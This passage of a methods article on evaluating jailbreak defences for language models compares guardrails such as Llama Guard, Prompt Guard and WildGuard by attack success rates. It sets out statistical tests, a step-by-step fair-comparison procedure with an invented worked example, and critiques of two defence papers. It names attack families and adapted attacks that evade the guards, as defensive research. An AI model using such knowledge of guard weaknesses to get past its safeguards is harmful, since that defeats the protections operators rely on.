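| WildGuard | Prompts | 35.2% | 14.3% |

Llama Guard looks far better than Prompt Guard by PGR, but Prompt Guard is ahead by ASR. Llama Guard barely improves on having no guardrail by ASR. The order of WildGuard's two versions also reverses between the two metrics.

Part of the reason is that PGR measures different things for the two kinds of guardrail. For a guardrail that screens prompts, every malicious prompt it passes counts against it, even if the model refuses to answer. For guardrails that screen answers, PGR equals ASR for every attack in Wang and colleagues' results, so an attempt that the model refused evidently doesn't count. These guardrails therefore get credit for the model's own refusals. Wang and colleagues also use PGR as one of five equally weighted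 parts of an overall score. Without PGR, Llama Guard's answer-screening version would drop from second to third in the ranking by that score, swapping places with a version of SelfDefend, which screens prompts with a second language model.

ASR has a weakness too, since it depends on the model behind the guardrail. Prompt Guard blocked none of the 315 Bengali prompts in Wang and colleagues' tests, but only 4.4% of them succeeded because Llama 3 rarely gave harmful answers to them. The rate was the same with no guardrail. With a more compliant model, Prompt Guard would have had a much higher ASR. Luo and Han tested defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 partly because attacks on those models succeed often enough to show differences between defences.

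When an operator knows which model the guardrail will protect, attack success rate (ASR) on that model is the better measure. For a guardrail meant for many models, the share of malicious prompts it lets through is more informative, but only when comparing it with other guardrails that screen prompts.

### What 100 goals can show

Many studies test each attack on 100 harmful goals. A confidence interval shows how far chance in the choice of goals could have moved the result. The Wilson interval is a standard one for proportions. If attacks succeed for a share *p* of *n* goals, its limits are

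$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 successes in 100 it runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, and for 20 successes from 13.3% to 28.9%. It covers only chance, so a biased judge can push the result outside it.

Overlap between the two intervals doesn't mean the defences could easily be equal, because both results would have to be off in opposite directions. It is better to test the difference directly. If the two results come from separate sets of 100 goals, equally good defences would show a gap at least this large about 5% or 7% of the time, depending on which standard test is used. If the true rates are 10% and 20%, a test with 100 goals per defence has only about an even chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% four times out of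 five would take nearly 700 goals per defence.

A paired test, which counts only the goals where the defences differ, can do better, depending on how far the successes overlap. In both of these invented cases, attacks succeed for 10 goals against defence A and 20 against defence B:

| Goals where attacks succeed against | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both defences | 9 | 2 |
| A only | 1 | 8 |
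| B only | 11 | 18 |
| Neither | 79 | 72 |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 0.6% | 7.6% |

Two equally good defences would very rarely produce an 11-to-1 split (case 1), but would produce an 18-to-8 split (case 2) more often. The 95% interval for the difference in ASR runs from about 3.5 to 16.5 points in case 1, and from just above zero to nearly 20 points in case 2.

Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two totals. In Luo and Han's tests on Vicuna, for example, the ReNeLLM attack succeeded on 60 of 100 goals against WildGuard and 47 against a perplexity filter combined with gpt-oss-safeguard. If the 47 goals are all among the 60, chance would produce a result this lopsided about 0.02% of the time. If the two sets of goals overlap as little as possible, it would do so about 21% of the time. Publishing the result for each goal would show how much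 the sets overlap.

Small gaps at the top of a ranking often mean little. In Wang and colleagues' results, the five lowest average attack success rates lie between 13.5% and 15.0%. The two lowest, 13.5% and 14.1%, belong to two versions of GuardReasoner, one that screens prompts and one that screens answers. If the individual results are independent, the 0.6-point difference between these two averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

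### Many prompts from one goal

Generating more prompts from the same goals adds less information than the number of prompts suggests. Six of Wang and colleagues' nine attacks start from the same 100 requests in JailbreakBench. That makes 600 results for each guardrail, but a model that readily answers a request in one form will probably answer it in others. If *N* results come in groups of *k* for each goal, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

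$$\frac{N}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 600 results are worth about 171. If the ASR is 20%, the margin of error is then about 6 points either way, rather than the 3 that a calculation with 600 would give.

The same applies to Zizzo and colleagues' GCG and AutoDAN prompts, which share their harmful requests.

Evaluators can avoid overcounting by treating each goal as one observation. For each of the 100 goals, they would count how many of the six attacks succeed against each defence, take the difference, and then test whether the mean of the 100 differences is zero. More attacks per goal still help, because they make each difference less noisy and cover more ways of asking. But evaluators need more goals to learn how the defences would handle other kinds of harmful requests.

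## A procedure for a fair comparison, step by step

A team that has looked at its test results can't make the test data unseen again, so a fair comparison depends on doing things in the right order. These ten steps combine the requirements of the four views:

1. State the claim and the threat model, because they determine which data and attacks are relevant.
2. List what each defence trained on, because familiar test prompts would favour it.
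3. Remove duplicates across all the data, and keep prompts with the same harmful request together, so that no request ends up on both sides of a split.
4. Reserve whole sources for testing, because prompts from one source share formats and templates.
5. Give every method the same stated number of trials on validation data, with its published settings as the first trial, because extra tuning is an advantage in itself.
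6. Set thresholds on harmless prompts that serve no other purpose, so that all defences block about the same share of ordinary use.
7. Freeze all weights, prompts and thresholds and save a dated record, so that others can check that nothing changed later.
8. Run the test once, because picking the best of several runs turns test data into validation data. If a bug forces another run, report both.
9. Attack each frozen defence with attacks adapted to it, at equal effort, because real attackers will adapt.
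10. Report counts and intervals for each source, because averages hide weaknesses.

### An invented comparison

This example is invented. A team wants to protect a company's chatbot with a detector it has built, which gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1. The baselines are a perplexity filter and a guard, which is a language model that answers yes or no when asked whether a prompt is a jailbreak.

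The team claims that the detector catches more jailbreaks than either baseline at the same false positive rate (FPR), which should be about 2% or less. In its threat model, attackers know how each defence works but see only the chatbot's replies, and have 20 attempts per harmful goal.

The team has eight sources of jailbreaks. The guard's developers disclose that they trained it on one of these sources, so the team puts that source in the training pool. Removing duplicates leaves 7,600 of the 8,450 jailbreaks.

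| Pool | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6,000 from four sources | 12,000 | Fitting the detector |
| Validation | 1,000 from a fifth source | 2,000 | Choosing among 20 versions of each method |
| Calibration | None | 2,000 from the company's chatbot | Setting thresholds |
| Test | 600 from the other three sources, each with a different goal | 1,000 later prompts from the chatbot and 1,000 emails from a new source | Measuring the frozen methods |

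The team gives each method 20 trials. For the perplexity filter, it tries five scoring models, each on whole prompts and with three window lengths. For the guard, it tries 20 wordings of the instructions, and for the detector, 20 combinations of layer and training data. The team then keeps the version of each method that catches the most validation jailbreaks while blocking at most 2% of harmless validation prompts.

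The guard has no threshold to adjust, so the team matches the other two methods to its block rate. The guard blocks 40 of the 2,000 calibration prompts, or 2.0%. The team sets each of the other thresholds at that method's 40th highest calibration score, which is a perplexity of 640 for the filter and a score of 0.83 for the detector. The team then freezes everything and runs the test.

For the adapted attacks, two specialists spend three days on each defence and then attack it with 100 new goals. These are the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

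| | Perplexity filter | Guard | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-plays caught (of 200) | 1% (0–4%) | 78% (72–83%) | 75% (69–80%) |
| Optimised strings caught (of 200) | 90% (85–93%) | 75% (69–80%) | 86% (81–90%) |
| Professional framings caught (of 200) | 0% (0–2%) | 69% (62–75%) | 46% (39–53%) |
| Chatbot prompts blocked (of 1,000) | 2.1% (1.4–3.2%) | 1.9% (1.2–2.9%) | 2.0% (1.3–3.1%) |
| Emails blocked (of 1,000) | 3.5% (2.5–4.8%) | 2.3% (1.5–3.4%) | 2.6% (1.8–3.8%) |
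| Adapted attacks that succeed (of 100 goals) | 84% (76–90%) | 41% (32–51%) | 63% (53–72%) |

The claim fails because the guard catches 444 of the 600 jailbreaks and the detector catches 414. The guard catches 90 that the detector misses, and the detector catches 60 that the guard misses. In a paired test, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and the 95% interval for the guard's lead is 1 to 9 percentage points. The detector is still better on optimised strings, so an operator who mostly sees those might prefer it.

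Now suppose that the team had chosen the detector's threshold on the test data, by looking for the highest F1 score. This would have lowered the threshold from 0.83 to 0.61:

| Method | Detection rate | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, threshold chosen on the test data | 82.0% | 4.4% | 0.83 |
| Guard | 74.0% | 2.1% | 0.82 |
| Detector, frozen threshold | 69.0% | 2.3% | 0.78 |
| Perplexity filter | 30.3% | 2.8% | 0.43 |

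The detector would have moved from second place to first on both detection rate and F1, and only the FPR column would have shown why. Using the harmless test prompts only to match the guard's FPR would have distorted the comparison much less. The detector's FPR would have fallen from 2.3% to 2.1%, its detection rate would have dropped slightly or stayed the same, and it would still have come second.

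### What served to tune NeuroArmor?

*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that works on a model's internal activations. For each prompt, the defence constructs three safe variants on the same topic and compares their activations with the prompt's. If the prompt's activations differ too much from the variants', it steers the model towards a refusal or a harmless answer. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 41.56% to 1.57%, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 30.26% to 22.05%.

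Lin and colleagues describe a 70/10/20 split into training, validation and test data. Their jailbreak counts match this split, since 8,456 training prompts and 2,416 test prompts are 70% and 20% of 12,080. But they measured the false positive rate (FPR) on all 2,925 harmless prompts, not just those in the test set. If they tuned the defence on any of the others, the reported FPR of 22.05% could be too low.

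Lin and colleagues report that they didn't train the detector on any of the pool. Its training data included 40 harmless examples from a separate source, and they found no exact overlap between that source and the pool. They also say that they fixed the thresholds, routing rules and steering strengths before the final test. However, they don't say which harmless prompts they looked at when choosing these settings, and they don't mention the choice of layer or the number of variants in that statement. The natural data for making such choices would have been the validation part of the harmless data, which belongs to the pool.

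It is therefore unclear from the paper whether part of the pool was used for tuning, but we can bound the effect in one case. NeuroArmor refused 645 of the 2,925 prompts. If only the validation tenth influenced the settings, the FPR on the rest would be at most 24.5%, reached if none of the 645 were in that tenth. That is still well below the undefended model's 30.26%. If the training part was also used for tuning, we could not calculate a useful bound. Lin and colleagues could remove the doubt by reporting the FPR on the test fifth alone. With about 585 prompts, its margin of error would be roughly 3 points either way.

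Their results for other settings are a reason to want that figure:

| Setting | ASR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| One safe variant | 4.80% | 37.80% |
| Two | 2.40% | 36.10% |
| Three (chosen) | 1.57% | 22.05% |
| Four | 1.52% | 22.15% |
| Five | 1.48% | 22.20% |

The false positive rate (FPR) drops by 14 points when a third variant is added, then stays almost the same with more. Removing any one of three steering operations raises it to about 35%. These jumps could come from tuning that the weaker versions didn't receive or from a real interaction between the parts. Steering at earlier layers gave an FPR of 5% to 6%, with an attack success rate of 10% to 17%. Those FPRs are so far below the undefended model's that the layer test may have used different harmless prompts. If it used the same ones, many operators would prefer an earlier layer to the chosen one.

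The jailbreak test is also easier than the word "held-out" suggests. The 2,416 test prompts consist of 300 from each of eight attack families and 16 from a ninth. These counts are consistent with a split within each family, so the training data probably included every type of attack in the main test. On SafeMTData, a separate set of 600 multi-turn attacks, the defence cut the ASR from 83.67% to 13.83%, a reduction of 83%, compared with 96% in the main test. The paper also reports that 18% of held-out prompts exactly matched stored entries from the training stage, but doesn't explain how this is possible if, as it also reports, no prompt or goal appears on both sides of the split.

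In the comparison with baselines, Lin and colleagues report an FPR of 9.61% for Llama Guard 3 and 22.05% for NeuroArmor, but the 9.61% probably counts only the guardrail's own blocks. Llama 3 itself already refuses 30.26% of the harmless prompts, and a guardrail placed around it can't undo those refusals. If the 9.61% leaves those out, the combined FPR is between 30.26% and 39.87%, and NeuroArmor does better on both measures.

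NeuroArmor also has lower ASR and FPR than the two other baselines, which steer the model's activations without using NeuroArmor's safe variants. Lin and colleagues made all three methods steer at the same layer to keep the comparison fair, though a layer that suits one method may not suit another. They don't report a search budget for the baselines.

They did check the answers more thoroughly than most, reviewing the responses to all 2,416 jailbreaks by hand. They found 24 harmful responses with NeuroArmor, 255 with Llama Guard, 324 and 371 with the steering baselines, and 579 with no defence. Llama Guard has the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the three baselines but the fewest harmful responses, because their ASR counts any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack.

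They also ran four kinds of adapted attack, which succeeded between 8.4% and 15.6% of the time on Llama 3. They report no such attacks on the baselines, so these figures show a weakness in NeuroArmor but not how it compares with the baselines under adapted attack.

### What CASCADE's second stage can confirm

In CASCADE, Luo and Han selected defences using one set of goals and models, then tested those defences on another. The first stage used the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, with Vicuna and GPT-3.5 as the attacked models. The second used 200 goals from HarmBench and two newer models. Only 27 of the HarmBench goals (13.5%) overlap with the first set, and excluding them would still have left 173.

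This is close to the division between validation and test data in the procedure, and a better check than many papers offer. But Luo and Han retested only their three recommendations, one each for security, usefulness and efficiency. Each cell gives the average reduction in ASR, then the change in usefulness on ordinary requests:

| Recommended for | First stage | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
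|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% / −9.2% | 100.0% / +1.4% | 96.3% / −0.5% |
| Usefulness | 94.6% / −7.8% | 92.3% / −1.9% | 96.1% / −2.5% |
| Efficiency | 86.7% / −9.6% | 90.4% / −6.3% | 84.8% / −10.1% |

In the second stage, all three combinations still stop most of these attacks on newer models. The results don't confirm the reason for choosing between the first two, because on both new models the combination recommended for security preserves more usefulness than the one recommended for usefulness and reduces the ASR by at least as much. The combination recommended for usefulness is still faster and needs less memory.

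If the order can change among the retested combinations, it can also change among the others. Eight multi-stage combinations were attacked in the first round of testing, and only two of them appear in the second. Across five attacks, two models and 100 goals, the combination recommended for security let 25 of 1,000 attacks succeed, while two of the rejected combinations let through only 18 and 20. Those two were rejected because they reduced usefulness by more than 14%, but nobody knows whether they would do so on the newer models.

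Retesting all eight would have answered this, but the project had already used about 2,200 hours of graphics-card time. Retesting only the runner-up for each recommendation would have taken less.

Defences with similar average reductions in ASR can also let through very different numbers of attacks. On GPT-5.4-mini, the usefulness and efficiency recommendations reduce ASR by an average of 92.3% and 90.4%. The published rates imply that 3 of 1,000 attacks succeeded against the first and 44 against the second, 43 of them from ReNeLLM. The averages are close because the DSN attack succeeded on only 4 of 200 goals without a defence. A single remaining DSN success is therefore a quarter of that attack's original ASR, and lowers the average reduction over five attacks by 5 points.

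Luo and Han measured the FPR only in the second stage, on 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The rate was between 7.2% and 8.0% for the security and usefulness recommendations and 1.2% for the efficiency recommendation. An operator who can't accept the higher rates on such prompts would need a comparison at a matched FPR. The second stage used the same five attacks as the first, so it tested the combinations on new goals and models but not on new kinds of attack.

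### How older checklists compare

Most of the procedure has precedents outside jailbreak research. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe ten common pitfalls, including calibrating a threshold on the test data. They checked 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in every one. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and in 73%, training was influenced by test data or other information that would not normally be available.

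In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) studied data leakage, where a model benefits from information that it wouldn't have in real use. They collected reports of errors in 329 papers from 17 fields and sorted the leaks into eight types. They propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" with three written arguments: that training and test data never mix, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population the paper makes claims about.

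| Step in the procedure | Arp and colleagues | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | Define the threat model precisely | Match the test data to the claim |
| Duplicates and shared requests | Isolate the test data early | Look for duplicates and related samples |
| Whole sources for testing | Avoid biased samples and misleading patterns | Justify how the test data were sampled |
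| Equal search budgets | Include simple baselines | No counterpart |
| Separate calibration data | Tune thresholds on validation data | Keep test data out of every modelling step |
| Adapted attacks at equal effort | Assume an attacker who adapts to the proposed system | No counterpart |

Neither checklist requires evaluators to tune or attack the baselines as hard as the new method, so a paper could avoid all ten pitfalls and still run a baseline with poor settings. This requirement is the main one that a comparison of defences needs to add.

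Arp and colleagues cover how many false alarms an operator would see for each real attack, which the ten steps leave out. If the invented chatbot received one jailbreak per 1,000 harmless prompts, the guard would raise about 28 false alarms for each jailbreak caught.

Arp and colleagues also show how much the choice of sources can matter. A malware detector trained on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores detected 96.4% of the malware. When both kinds came from Google's store, it detected 84.6%, although accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The address of Google's store was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app.

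The info sheet would have helped most with NeuroArmor, because the sheet's first argument would have required Lin and colleagues to say which data they used to choose each setting. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leaving out such details can hide serious errors. They checked 12 papers on predicting civil war and found leaks in four, the same four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. Correcting the errors removed the advantage in three and shrank it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. Readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone. The sheet is meant for sciences that use machine learning as evidence, so it needs some adapting for research on new methods. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that nobody can verify a completed sheet without the code and data, and that a wrong one can give false reassurance.

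*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading about the ten pitfalls before designing an experiment, and rates this above further tuning. Disclosure of pitfalls hasn't obviously improved. Arp and colleagues found that authors discussed 22% of the pitfalls in their papers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which uses a different list for security research with language models, puts the share at 15.7%.

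### What a small group can afford

Most of the steps take little effort. Stating the claim, listing training data, removing exact duplicates, setting aside calibration prompts and freezing the settings take some days of work but almost no computing. Authors seem to agree that part of this is easy. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the people whose papers they had reviewed, 62% of those who replied thought that biased parameter selection was easy to avoid.

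The adapted attacks take the most resources, mainly specialists' time. In the invented example they need only 6,000 final attempts, but two specialists spend three days on each of three defences, which adds up to 18 person-days. A small group that can't complete every step should drop this one first. It must then drop the step for every defence and limit its claim to attackers who reuse existing jailbreaks. A group that keeps the step can spend less than three days on a defence that is already weak, such as a perplexity filter that lets through 198 of 200 ordinary role-play attacks.

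The next thing to cut is the search budget, by the same amount for every method. Reducing the number of wordings from 20 to five cuts the validation prompts the guard has to process from 60,000 to 15,000. The team can still try every threshold for the other two methods because it already has their scores. After that, the team can compare fewer baselines or protect only one model, which narrows the claim but doesn't bias the remaining results.

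The smallest comparison worth running uses one unseen source of jailbreaks and one collection of harmless prompts that resembles the intended use, with half of the harmless prompts used for calibration and half for testing. With 100 jailbreaks, it can detect only large differences between methods. The group should still publish each method's result on every prompt, so that other teams can run paired tests or add their own defence to the comparison.
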